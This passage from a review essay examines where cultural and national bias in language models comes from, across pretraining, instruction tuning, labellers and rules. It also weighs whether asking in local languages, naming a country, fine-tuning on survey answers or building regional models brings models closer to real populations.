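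AceGPT is weak evidence here because it refused to answer, which leaves it with no position rather than the wrong one. For illustration only, Nguyen and Ahmad filled in its missing answer with the middle of the scale. That put it at about (0.5, 1.5), nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, which they take as a sign that it did not move towards Arab values. But its first coordinate, 0.5, is further from the self-expression end than that of any of the ten models in the table. If the estimate can be trusted, AceGPT may have moved in the expected direction on that dimension.

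AceGPT is also a poor test of how training data affects a model's values. Naous and colleagues describe it as a version of Llama 2, an American model, tuned on Arabic instructions. If it kept Western values, they could have come from the text Llama 2 was trained on, which would support the explanation that Nguyen and Ahmad doubt. Naous and colleagues also asked it everything in English, and they concede that Arabic questions might have produced different answers.

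The Qwen and Yi results are open to the same objection. These models may have learned from a great deal of English text, or from answers written by Western models, and Nguyen and Ahmad measured neither. Without knowing what a Chinese model was trained on, we cannot treat it as a model with non-Western data. But when Wang and colleagues asked for the same lists in Chinese, ERNIE, which was trained on both Chinese and English text, scored 7.6 out of 10 for items from Chinese culture, compared with GPT-4's 1.8. That test was about holidays and songs, but it suggests that training data can make a large difference to a model's cultural assumptions.

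The questionnaire could still skew the results systematically, because asking in English and telling the model to be "an average human being" may both favour an English speaker's answers. But ChatGPT's answers to the World Values Survey also stayed close to those of English speakers when it was asked in five other languages, and the models in Zhang and colleagues' study leaned towards self-expression without any survey questions. These methods are unlikely to have separate faults that all skew the results in the same direction. Nguyen and Ahmad's results do show that nobody has yet established training data as the cause, and that anyone who reports a model's position should include a margin of error.

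The criticism therefore undermines claims about which country a model most resembles, but not the claim that models lean towards self-expression values. Tao and colleagues found that the nearest country changed from Sweden to Australia to the Netherlands to Finland across four OpenAI models. The models may really have changed between releases, but a friendlier or sharper prompt might have produced a different list.

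## Which stage of training produces the bias?

OpenAI argued in a January 2022 post that InstructGPT was biased towards the cultural values of English-speaking people because it learned to follow instructions in English. But InstructGPT's developers made at least four choices that could have tilted its values. They started from a model trained mostly on English text, collected nearly all their instructions in English, hired labellers from particular places who had opinions of their own, and gave those labellers rules about what counts as a good answer.

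In many projects these influences all bias the model in the same direction, so their effects can't be separated. In InstructGPT they may differ, because many of its labellers lived in Southeast Asia. For example, a labeller in Manila might compare two English answers about whether to move an ageing mother into a care home. The labeller may believe that children should look after their parents at home, while the guidelines favour an answer that leaves the decision to the user. If the trained model treats the question as a matter of personal choice, the cause could be the guidelines or the internet text rather than the language of the instructions.

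Each cause should leave a different trace. If pretraining text is responsible, the base model should already lean. Otherwise the lean should appear or grow during post-training, and then:

- if the language of the instructions matters, the lean should shrink when the same people write the same kind of answers in another language;
- if the labellers matter, it should change when different people follow the same rules;
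- if the rules matter, it should change when the same people follow different ones.

Most of the evidence comes from comparing base models with tuned ones. These comparisons can separate the effect of pretraining from the other three causes, but not the effects of those three from one another.

### Seven countries, before and after tuning

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared nine open models at several stages of training. Two were base models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The other seven, all built on those two, were Llama 2 Chat and two versions each of the chat models Tülu 2, Zephyr and Starling, one after instruction tuning and one after preference tuning.

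They selected the 245 questions in GlobalOpinionQA that pollsters had asked in each of seven countries: the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia. They then used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how closely each model's probabilities matched the answers in each country. The table shows how many points better Llama 2 matched Americans than it matched three other populations.

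| US lead over | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The base model matched Nigerians better than Americans, but the chat model matched Americans better. The same reversal happened in all the other models. The US lead over Germany, Australia and Brazil did not change significantly. OpenAI's phrase "English-speaking people" describes this pattern poorly, since English is the official language of Nigeria but not of Germany or Brazil.

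The study also shows that a model can shift this way without human labellers at the preference stage. For Tülu 2, Zephyr and Starling, GPT-4 judged which answers were better. Its judgements may reflect the preferences of people who labelled data for OpenAI, so the result doesn't rule out labellers as a source of the bias. Meta did use human feedback for Llama 2 Chat, but it never released the version from before preference tuning, so nobody outside the company can tell whether supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning caused the shift.

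Some of the shift may reflect how firmly tuned models answer. Take a question with two answers, and suppose that 70% of people in country X and 40% in country Y choose the first. In this made-up example, the model leans towards the first answer both before and after tuning:

| Model's chance of choosing the first answer | Match with X | Match with Y | X's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% (before) | 97.8 | 98.8 | −1.0 |
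| 90% (after) | 95.3 | 78.6 | +16.7 |

A base model that spreads its probability evenly across answers will match whichever country is most evenly divided. When tuning concentrates that probability on one answer, a slight existing lean can look like a new alignment with a different country. Differences in how closely the model matches each country can't show whether tuning amplified that lean or changed which answer the model favours. The distinction hardly matters to a user who asks once and reads one answer, but it matters for identifying which stage produced the bias.

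### Whose English?

Ryan and colleagues also looked for unequal treatment within English. They used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. The players were American, Indian or Nigerian. The models read each conversation up to just before the correct guess and tried to name the word.

The base models did about equally badly with American, Nigerian and Indian English, at about 5% accuracy for Llama 2 and 8% for Mistral. Instruction tuning raised accuracy for all three, but most for American English. In one of the two models built on Mistral, accuracy rose by 29 points for American conversations, 20 for Nigerian and 15 for Indian. In the other it rose by 36, 28 and 20 points. The gap between dialects grew from about one point to as much as 17, and preference tuning afterwards changed little. "English" is therefore too broad a label for the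 training data, since tuning helped speakers of some dialects much more than others.

The researchers then checked which languages the instruction data contained. Tülu's developers had meant to use English, but 13% of their examples were in other languages, mostly from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Zephyr's instruction data was 99.9% English. On a reading comprehension test, Tülu improved in all nine languages tested. On a second test, which asked models to extract an answer from a passage, Tülu improved in six of the nine, while Zephyr got significantly worse in six.

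A modest share of other languages in Tülu's training data greatly improved what it could do in them, but its opinions still moved towards those of Americans, as the other models' did. If the language of the instructions were the main cause, Tülu would be expected to shift less than Zephyr. The comparison is weak because the two models had different base models and different data. It does show, however, that text in one language can carry values from elsewhere. For example, a Korean answer from ChatGPT is counted as Korean data, although an American company's model wrote it.

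### A reward model whose opinions went nowhere

The reward model is the part of training that most directly learns people's preferences, so Ryan and colleagues examined the one used to train Starling. They collected 554 opinion questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. For each question, they had the reward model score 181 answers, each naming a different country, and ranked the countries by score. They reversed the ranking for negative questions, such as which country people never want to visit.

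The reward model seemed to rank countries much as Americans do. Among 21 countries that the polling company Gallup had asked Americans to rate, its ranking correlated at 0.93 with the 2017 poll and 0.85 with the 2023 poll, where 1 would mean an identical order. The UK, Canada and Japan came near the top, and Afghanistan and North Korea at the bottom. The full list fits this pattern less closely, with Morocco first, the United States second and Slovenia third.

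Starling, the chat model trained on these scores, had a country ranking that closely resembled those of Mistral and the other models built on Mistral, and had little in common with its reward model's. Ryan and colleagues ranked the countries for each language model by how predictable each answer was to that model.

The likely explanation is that the reward model scores only the answers the language model writes to the tuning prompts. If none of those prompts is about which country is best, the high score the reward model would give "Canada" never affects training, and the language model keeps its earlier associations. Ryan and colleagues conclude that the base model determines preferences on subjects the tuning prompts leave out. They compare reward scores with word probabilities, which also depend on how common a country's name is, so part of the mismatch may come from the method. The method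 less easily explains why models with the same base resemble each other so closely.

A labeller's beliefs about blasphemy or family honour can influence a model only through prompts that bring them out. Only about 1% of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model asked for a moral judgement. This weakens the link between labellers' culture and a model's values.

But some effect of tuning did carry over to the survey questions, even though they are also unlike most tuning prompts. Tuning teaches a model general habits, such as committing to one answer and avoiding anything that might offend. These habits probably affect its answers about religion or democracy even when the tuning prompts never raised those subjects, whereas a specific opinion about Canada does not.

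### Which side is the model on?

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found that post-training on English instructions doesn't push all models the same way, at least in international politics, so it doesn't always push them towards English speakers' values. They tested seven base models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones, along with their chat versions. Each model read short descriptions of conflicts, such as a military aircraft being shot down after straying into another country's airspace. It then had to choose which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent also swapped the countries' roles, and kept the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the two questions usually produced consistent answers.

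In English, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China, while the chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. Two other Chinese models also shifted towards China between their base and chat versions, but ended up near neutral. Another Chinese model, Yi, shifted slightly against China. All three Western models shifted away from China.

Six out of seven is only suggestive, because coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven one time in eight. A test that also counts the size of the shifts gives stronger support. Mistral's base model almost never answered with either of the two letters offered, so its starting point is practically unknown. Bladon and Bent also concede that a base model may have a preference that multiple-choice questions don't reveal. Qwen is the convincing case, because both versions answered readily and the difference between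 them was very large.

The title claims more than the experiment can show. It attributes Qwen's shift to post-training, but post-training includes labellers, company rules and answers written by other models, and Bladon and Bent didn't examine any of these separately. Alibaba may have hired patriotic labellers or written guidelines with Chinese law in mind. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025) calls for methods to separate bias caused by guardrails (a developer's restrictions on output) from bias caused by data.

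A company can evidently teach its model to defend the national position in a border dispute without making its answers on family or religion resemble those of the country's people. Nguyen and Ahmad placed Qwen 2.5 of the same size well to the self-expression side of the cultural map. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) compared three models with survey respondents in the United States, Poland and China. The worst match was between Qwen3-4B, a later and smaller Chinese model, and the Chinese respondents.

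Post-training also moves models in different directions on everyday manners. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave models situations in which a local custom conflicts with a personal preference, and asked them to recommend one or the other. In one situation, a visitor to a home in Afghanistan is about to go out with the family and would rather leave her hair uncovered. Compared with their base versions, the tuned Llama moved furthest towards personal preference and the tuned Qwen moved slightly the same way, while the tuned DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards custom.

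Borah and colleagues suggest that some tuning data rewards respect and appropriateness, while some rewards helping users do what they want. They did not test this, but if they are right, the developer's idea of a good answer would matter more than the language it was written in. The scale does not exactly match a division between Western and non-Western cultures, though, because a model that recommends a 15% to 20% tip in an American restaurant also counts as following custom.

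### Why Japan?

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, asked eight models 1,320 questions about culture in 24 languages, such as what values shape family life. They didn't name a country and told the models to choose the place themselves. Models usually picked a country where people speak the language of the question. When they picked another, the most common choices were Japan and the United States.

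To find the source of the bias, the researchers compared base and tuned versions of eight more models in English. The base models spread their choices fairly evenly across countries. The tuned versions concentrated on the United States and Japan, although six of the eight covered more countries in total than their base versions, with many countries appearing only once or twice.

They could follow the change step by step in the OLMo family of models because its developer publishes intermediate versions. The table gives the entropy of the models' choices, which is 1 when a model spreads its choices evenly over countries and 0 when it always picks the same country.

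| Model | Base | After instruction tuning | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

In every case, most of the narrowing happened during instruction tuning, before any preference judgements were used. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues say later training only marginally reversed it. That is fair for the small models, but the 32B version recovered half of what it had lost. Cohere (2026), a Canadian AI company, reports a possible reason for the narrowing. It tagged its own training data at each stage and found that cultural signals were lost in the post-training data.

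These results are good evidence that instruction tuning changes which cultures a model mentions. They are weaker evidence about the role of English, because the stage comparison used only English questions and English instructions alone would not obviously make a model mention Japan more often. The base models also completed a sentence while the tuned models answered a question, which may account for some of the difference. A model that often mentions Japanese tea ceremonies also does not necessarily give the opinions that Japanese people hold.

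### Answers that safety training holds back

The effect of company rules is clearest when a model refuses to answer. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) argue that some apparent ignorance of other cultures is actually refusal, which they call the alignment veto. Their study covers 26 models and 864 survey questions from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They classed 29 of the questions as sensitive, on subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance.

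When a model begins a refusal, it still assigns some probability to each point on the answer scale. Zahraei and colleagues rescaled those probabilities to add up to 1, calculated the average answer they implied, and compared it with the average answer in the country. Their score is

1 − |model's answer − country's average| / (top of the scale − bottom of the scale)

On the sensitive questions, the answers that models held back scored 0.718 and the ones they gave freely scored 0.690. The held-back answers were better in 19 of the 23 safety-trained models.

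Stronger evidence comes from an OLMo model with 32 billion parameters, which refused 9% of sensitive questions after instruction tuning, 19% after preference tuning with DPO and 36% after a final round of reinforcement learning. The accuracy of the answers it did give rose from 0.60 to 0.67 and stayed there. This suggests that later training did not erase what the model had learned about these countries, since that should have lowered accuracy. The researchers could also raise refusals from 0% to 100% by adjusting one direction in a model's internal activity, and when they removed that direction, the model gave an answer.

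The claim that the hidden answers are better is less secure. The difference between the two scores is less than a tenth of a step on a four-point scale, and the refused and answered cases involve different questions. A model about to refuse may also spread its probability more evenly, which would bring it closer to a divided population even if it had learned nothing about that population. Zahraei and colleagues reply that a general flaw in the measurement would also show up on less sensitive questions, and it does not. But when they used a broader set of 222 sensitive questions, the gap in average scores did not reappear.

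The 29 questions fall into three groups. Models often refused 11 but were fairly accurate when they answered. They handled nine well. They answered the remaining nine readily but wrongly, and most of those were about gender equality. Removing refusals would not improve the answers in that last group. Safety training also doesn't have to produce many refusals, since GPT-5 refused sensitive questions hardly more often than harmless ones and had the highest accuracy on the sensitive ones.

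A model's refusal to discuss homosexuality is also poor evidence of English speakers' values, because most Americans and Britons would answer a survey question about it. The refusal reflects a company's caution, which a company could adopt in any language and with labellers from anywhere.

### What the pretraining text contributes

The results so far suggest that pretraining contributes little of the bias, but a base model with a neutral score can still pass on bias, because it supplies the continuations that tuning makes more or less likely. Its training text is usually mostly English. OpenAI reported that about 93% of the words in GPT-3's training text were English, and Meta put the English share for Llama 2 at about 90%.

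The amount of text available in a language affects how many countries a model mentions when questioned in that language. In the Japan study, models mentioned an average of 157 different countries when the questions were in English, 62 in Sundanese and 38 in Amharic. Across the 24 languages, this number had a correlation of 0.84 with the language's share of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that many developers train on.

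*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced the moral reasoning of an OLMo model back to matching passages in its training data. Most matches were in the pretraining text, though answers in languages other than English drew more on later stages. This is some evidence that pretraining influences the model's moral reasoning, but a matching passage may not have caused the answer, and the pretraining text would tend to produce the most matches anyway because it is the largest collection.

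English text might also affect answers in other languages by shaping how a model processes them. A language model passes each word through a stack of layers, and researchers can convert the state of a middle layer into words to see what the model would produce if it stopped there. Chris Wendler and colleagues did this with Llama 2 in 2024. When the model translated a French word into Chinese, the middle layers often gave the English word a higher probability than the Chinese one, which became more likely only near the final layer. In 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues found a similar pattern in several newer models writing ordinary sentences, mainly for words that carry meaning, such as nouns and verbs.

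A model can represent the Chinese word for "flower" in a form that resembles the English word without adopting anyone's view of abortion, so the experiments do not show that these models think like English speakers. English associations could still reach Chinese answers through these English-like representations. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues report in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* that models often default to English-centric answers in other languages even though they have the local knowledge.

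### Chinese text has a slant of its own

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*), Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the language of a question makes a great deal of difference to a model's politics. It should make little difference if everything passed through an English point of view. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English, translated the answers into one language, and had nine research assistants judge which was more favourable to the Chinese government. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question 75% of the time. For questions not about China, the split was about even.

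Waight and colleagues attribute this to propaganda in the training text. They compared a large public collection of Chinese web pages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. About 1.6% of the pages shared long passages with these articles, which is 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share was 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer could not remove the material just by blocking those sites. Commercial models could complete distinctive phrases from state media, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data.

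They then tested the effect directly by giving Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on little Chinese, extra pretraining on one of three kinds of Chinese text: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on similar subjects, or ordinary web pages. Every version then went through the same kind of English-language post-training. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions about China asked in Chinese more favourably than the original almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a smaller effect in the same direction. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

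A wider comparison covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its language's speakers. In countries with less press freedom, commercial models tended to describe governments more favourably in the local language than in English. These countries differ from others in many ways, so this pattern alone would prove little, and Waight and colleagues treat it as one of several pieces of evidence. They also acknowledge that nobody outside the companies knows how closely their Llama experiment resembles commercial training. Messing, one of the study's authors, says the team ran these audits in 2023 and 2024, and that newer models complete state-media phrases at higher rates than the models in the paper.

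Adding text in other languages to reduce a model's English bias may not make the model reflect the values of the people who speak those languages. Such text contains what people were free to publish, which in some countries is closer to the government's values than to the population's. More Chinese text, for example, may move a model's answers towards the Chinese government's values in ways that many Chinese people would not welcome.

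Of the studies described here, the Llama experiment also comes closest to testing a single cause. It changed the pretraining text and kept the English post-training the same, and the model's political answers still changed. Testing the inference behind OpenAI's "thus" would require the reverse experiment, in which two copies of one base model are trained with the same bilingual labellers and the same rules, one on instructions and answers in English and the other on instructions and answers in, say, Tagalog. If the two models gave different answers about care homes, even when asked in the same language, the language of the instructions would be the reason. None of the studies ran that experiment. Ryan and colleagues came closest to OpenAI's question, but they had to work with finished models that differed in several ways at once.

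## Do other languages, prompts or local data bring a model closer to a population?

A developer can try to correct a cultural bias without knowing which stage of training produced it. Prompting in the population's own language takes almost no effort, and naming the country takes one sentence. Fine-tuning on local answers requires data and some computing power, and building a model for one country or region usually requires far more of both. All of these methods can change a model's answers, but it is harder to show that the new answers are closer to what people in the country think, because most tests compare the model with a national average on a short questionnaire.

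### Asking in the population's language

Asking a model a question in Indonesian may not bring out Indonesian assumptions, even though Indonesians write most of the text in that language. Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* that models first solve a task in a way that depends little on the target language, and then translate the result. They were studying why models write poorly in languages with little training text, and did not look at values. If models produce advice in the same way, its content may be largely fixed before they translate it into Indonesian.

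Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, separated the effect of language from that of naming a country. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) They gave Hofstede's 24-question survey to four OpenAI models and two DeepSeek models in English and Chinese, with and without an instruction to answer as someone from China or the United States. The table shows the average gap between the models and China per dimension, calculated from the paper's totals across six dimensions.

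| Country named in the prompt | English prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 31.8 |
| China | 26.3 | 29.4 |

Asking in Chinese reduced the gap between the models and China by 15%, and naming China in English reduced it by 30%, which was more than doing both. Even naming China in English left the models further from China than they were from the United States when asked in English with no country named, a gap of 18.2.

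Individual models differed widely from these averages. GPT-4.1 came within 14.9 points of China when asked in Chinese, which Luther and Brown count as strong alignment, while both DeepSeek models stayed closer to the United States than to China under every combination. The study covered only two countries, so it also can't show whether Chinese prompts moved models towards China in particular or just away from the United States.

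Other evidence on language is mixed. Tao and colleagues cite research covering 14 countries and languages in which asking in the local language did not produce answers that matched national surveys. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a 64-country comparison by Liu, Kaneko and Chu in which it helped modestly. Language is also a crude substitute for a country, because Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese are each spoken in countries with different values, and many people have to write in English at work but don't want to sound American.

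### Fluent Indonesian, individualist advice

In The Jakarta Post, Gareth Barkin, an anthropologist at the University of Puget Sound in the United States, gives the example of a friend who asked ChatGPT in Indonesian how to handle a family dispute. ChatGPT replied in flawless Indonesian, advising him to put his own preferences first, communicate directly and consider cutting off relatives who did not respect his boundaries.

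Barkin questioned ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English and Indonesian in a study published in the *International Review of Modern Sociology*. One of his tests used the word *malu*, which is usually translated as "shame". Anthropologists describe it as a shared social awareness, which someone might feel after speaking out of turn in front of elders. All three models mentioned this social side when Barkin asked for a definition, but treated *malu* as a private emotion when a scenario merely used the word. One typical answer recommended self-reflection and building confidence.

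Barkin does not say in his newspaper article how many answers he collected or how he compared them. He also judges the answers by what scholars have written about Indonesian traditions rather than by what Indonesians today say they want, and some Indonesians may want help with their confidence. His examples are good evidence that answers in fluent Indonesian can carry individualist assumptions, but they don't show how often this happens.

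### The language a model reasons in

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning can be in a different language from the question. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, made four open models reason in 15 languages by starting the reasoning with a translation of "Okay, the user is asking". They then measured how widely 15 answers to each World Values Survey question were spread over the options, on a scale from 0, if the model always gave the same answer, to 100, if it chose every option equally often.

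| Model | Reasoning in English | Asked for novel answers | Question in 15 languages | Reasoning in 15 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0 | 52.7 | 52.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.6 | 38.0 | 45.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.1 | 53.4 | 46.1 | 50.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 52.3 | 54.7 | 67.2 | 73.3 |

Reasoning in several languages gave the widest spread in three of the four models. In Qwen3-32B, simply asking for novel answers worked better.

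However, a wider spread of answers does not necessarily match a population better. If 90% of a country's people choose the same answer to a two-option question, a model that always gives that answer is 10 percentage points away from the real share. A model that splits evenly between the two options gets the top score for diversity but is 40 points away. Xu and Zhang acknowledge that their measure is only a proxy for cultural pluralism.

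*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) compares the moral verdicts eight models gave when they reasoned about the same everyday disputes in English and in Chinese. Even in the quarter of cases where the two lines of reasoning were most alike, the verdict changed 14% of the time. The language of reasoning may therefore affect a verdict, although some verdicts would also change if a model reasoned twice in the same language. A changed verdict is also not necessarily closer to the one Chinese people would give.

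### Naming the country

Tao and colleagues ran the largest test of cultural prompting. For each of 107 countries and territories, they told five OpenAI models to answer the ten questions behind the cultural map as an average person born and living there.

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries that got closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80% |
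| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 78% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71% |

The last column is a poor measure of success because it counts every improvement, however small. Naming the country brought GPT-3 closer to 80% of countries but reduced its average distance by only 12%. It brought GPT-4o closer to 71% of countries and reduced its average distance by 35%. The biggest gains were for countries far from the default. For example, GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36.

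For the three newer models, naming the country made no difference or made the match worse in the remaining 19% to 29% of countries (between 20 and 31). Some of these failures were almost unavoidable. For example, GPT-4o's default answers were already so close to the Finnish average that nearly any change would have increased the distance.

But when GPT-4o answered as a Finn, its distance from real Finns rose from 0.20 to 2.43, which is as far as its default answers were from the average country. Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland had similar results. Naming Taiwan increased the distance from 2.40 to 3.94, even though the default left plenty of room for improvement. A developer could leave out the country's name wherever the default is closer, but would need local survey data to know where that is.

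### Prompts written by software

In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could write a better cultural prompt than a person. One language model proposes instructions, and the software measures how close each one brings the target model to a set of countries and keeps the best. They optimised the prompt on 80% of the countries and tested it on the other 20%, rotating the groups until every country had been in the test set.

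The table shows average distances on the cultural map for the best of their four set-ups. The hand-written prompt was "You are a citizen of" followed by the country's name.

| Model | No country named | Hand-written prompt | Optimised prompt, held-out countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
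| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The optimised prompt performed best on four of the five models, by a wide margin on Llama 4. When a small model proposed the instructions, however, the same software produced prompts for Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS 20B that did worse than the hand-written sentence. Eren and colleagues also found that some prompts improved the average match but worsened it for particular countries.

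Testing on new countries is a strength of this study because it shows that the prompts did not merely fit the countries used to write them. But the study used the same ten questions throughout, so an instruction could have improved the score by suiting those questions and their answer scales, without improving the model's responses in a conversation about a family dispute. A stronger test would use new questions as well as new countries.

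### A population's views or a stereotype?

A model can move closer to a country on the map without having learned what people there think. A model told to answer as a Jordanian may give religious answers because it has learned how Jordanians answer surveys, or because its training text describes Jordanians as religious. Either would bring it closer to the Jordanian average. The result for Finland looks more like a stereotype, since GPT-4o matched Finns much better when the prompt did not mention Finland.

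Models can vary their answers too little when they answer as different people. Czolgowski and Iyasele asked three models to rate how important God is in their lives from 1 to 10, answering as 63 types of people defined by country, sex, age and education. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37% of real respondents chose 10. Bielik, a Polish model, chose 5 in 90% of its answers for this group. Gemma3-12B, a Google model, chose 7 for almost every type of person in all three countries. The profiles changed Gemma's answers too little to portray each group accurately, or even to stereotype it much.

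Even a model that perfectly imitated the average person would be a poor guide to a population. The average Chinese answer to the question about God was 2.8, but 52% of Chinese respondents chose 1. A model that always answered 3 would be close to the average, but most Chinese respondents did not choose 3. Luther and Brown's survey has the same limitation because they asked the models how "the average person" feels.

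Asking a model what percentage of a group holds each opinion may work better than asking it to answer as a member of that group. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite research by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, who found that models describe the distribution of a group's opinions more accurately than they reproduce it when answering repeatedly as members of the group.

*The Culture Within* (2026) compares how often Llama, Gemma and Qwen models picked a country's documented behaviour from a list with how often they produced it in their own words. When the prompt named only the country, the models picked the right behaviour in 76% to 87% of cases but produced it in only 58% to 75%. Multiple-choice surveys may therefore overstate how much cultural prompting helps someone who wants advice.

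Telling the model the local norm as well as the country raised agreement in written answers by another 8 to 13 points. For countries outside the English-speaking world, the models followed a correctly stated norm in 88% to 92% of cases when the prompt named the country and in 61% to 67% when it didn't. They also followed wrong norms, so when the prompt contradicted the documented norm, agreement with the real behaviour fell to between 16% and 43%, lower than with no cultural information. How well a detailed prompt works therefore depends heavily on whether its author knows the culture.

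One way to get better cultural norms is to derive them from survey data. Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025), in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, did this automatically with a limited amount of data, then either put the norms in the prompt or trained the model on reasoning that used them. Both methods improved alignment, and models with stronger reasoning benefited more.

### Training on local answers

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it can also change how well the model matches people whose answers were not in the training data. For example, Czolgowski and Iyasele took the five types of people that each model matched worst, which were all American for Bielik and all Chinese for Qwen3-4B. They trained each model on these people's most common answers to about 200 survey questions, none of them about religion. Training took less than 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. They then asked each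 model the question about God again.

They measured error with the same kind of distance as Jo, as a share of the scale's length. The table shows the change in error, so a negative number is an improvement.

| People | Bielik, trained on American answers | Qwen, trained on Chinese answers |
|---|---|---|
| The five target groups | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other Americans | +6.3% | – |
| Other Chinese people | – | +27.6% |
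| All Americans | – | −13.5% |
| All Chinese people | +50.2% | – |
| Slovaks | −10.4% | +1.6% |

Bielik improved for all five target groups on a question it had not been trained on. Czolgowski and Iyasele take this as a sign that it learned cultural patterns that carry over between subjects. But their breakdown by country suggests a simpler explanation, that training moved Bielik's answers up the scale for everyone. This improved the match for Americans and Slovaks, who are fairly religious, and worsened it for the Chinese, who mostly are not. Among the other Americans, the match improved for half and worsened for half.

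Qwen's results were worse. Training it on Chinese people's answers moved its answers for some of those people further towards strong religious belief. Its smaller size and slightly smaller amount of training data may have contributed, but the experiment cannot separate these causes.

There is some evidence that training on survey data can help with other tasks. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe CultureLLM, for which Li and colleagues expanded a few World Values Survey questions into larger training sets and tuned a separate version of a model for each culture. These versions got better at tasks such as detecting offensive language. Keeping them separate also limits the damage seen with Bielik, because a version trained on American answers doesn't have to answer Chinese users.

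Training can also damage a model's other abilities. In Jo's quiz-show experiment, a model lost its creative ability, which is a reason to check for such damage. Czolgowski and Iyasele tested only the question about God, so their results don't show whether this happened.

Developers can also train on people's judgements of chatbot answers in many languages. Translating existing comparisons between answers is cheaper than collecting new ones, but an American labeller's choices still reflect American preferences after they are translated into Swahili. Czolgowski and Iyasele interpret an earlier study by Jinnai, on Japanese moral judgements, as evidence that the cultural content of training data matters more than its language.

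Data written by local people avoids this problem. In Cohere's Aya project, volunteers from many countries wrote instructions and answers in their own languages. The Community Alignment dataset applies the same idea to comparisons. But local judgements may add little when they mostly concern qualities that people everywhere want. Oh and colleagues trained country-specific reward models on PRISM, and these predicted local choices at best a few points better than a global model.

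### Models built for a country or region

SEA-LION for Southeast Asia, Sahabat-AI for Indonesia, Latam-GPT for Latin America and Apertus from Switzerland are attempts to reduce dependence on American and Chinese companies. A local developer can choose the training text, the labellers and the rules, which users of a foreign model can't do, but in practice the choice is often narrower. Barkin writes that SEA-LION and other regional projects like it add local vocabulary and cultural information to an existing American model, so much of the original training remains.

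Fluency in Indonesian, or good marks in an Indonesian school exam, would not show that such a model shares Indonesians' values. To test that fairly, researchers would put the same questions, in the local language, to the local model and the foreign model it started from, then compare both models' answers with a survey of the population. If the local model's answers were no closer to the survey results, the extra training would have improved its language skills but not its cultural alignment.

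Czolgowski and Iyasele's results for Bielik come part of the way to such a test. These are the errors on the question about God before any fine-tuning:

| Model | Chinese people | Slovaks | Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma3-12B (United States) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3-4B (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

The survey data included no Poles, so Slovaks stood in for them. Comparing one model's scores across populations is misleading, because a population in which half the people give the same answer is easier to match than a divided one. Bielik did better than Gemma for all three countries, but its advantage was largest for Slovaks, at 19%, compared with 13% for Chinese people and 2% for Americans. That may reflect some regional knowledge, but the evidence is weak because it rests on a single question and a neighbouring country rather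 than Poland.

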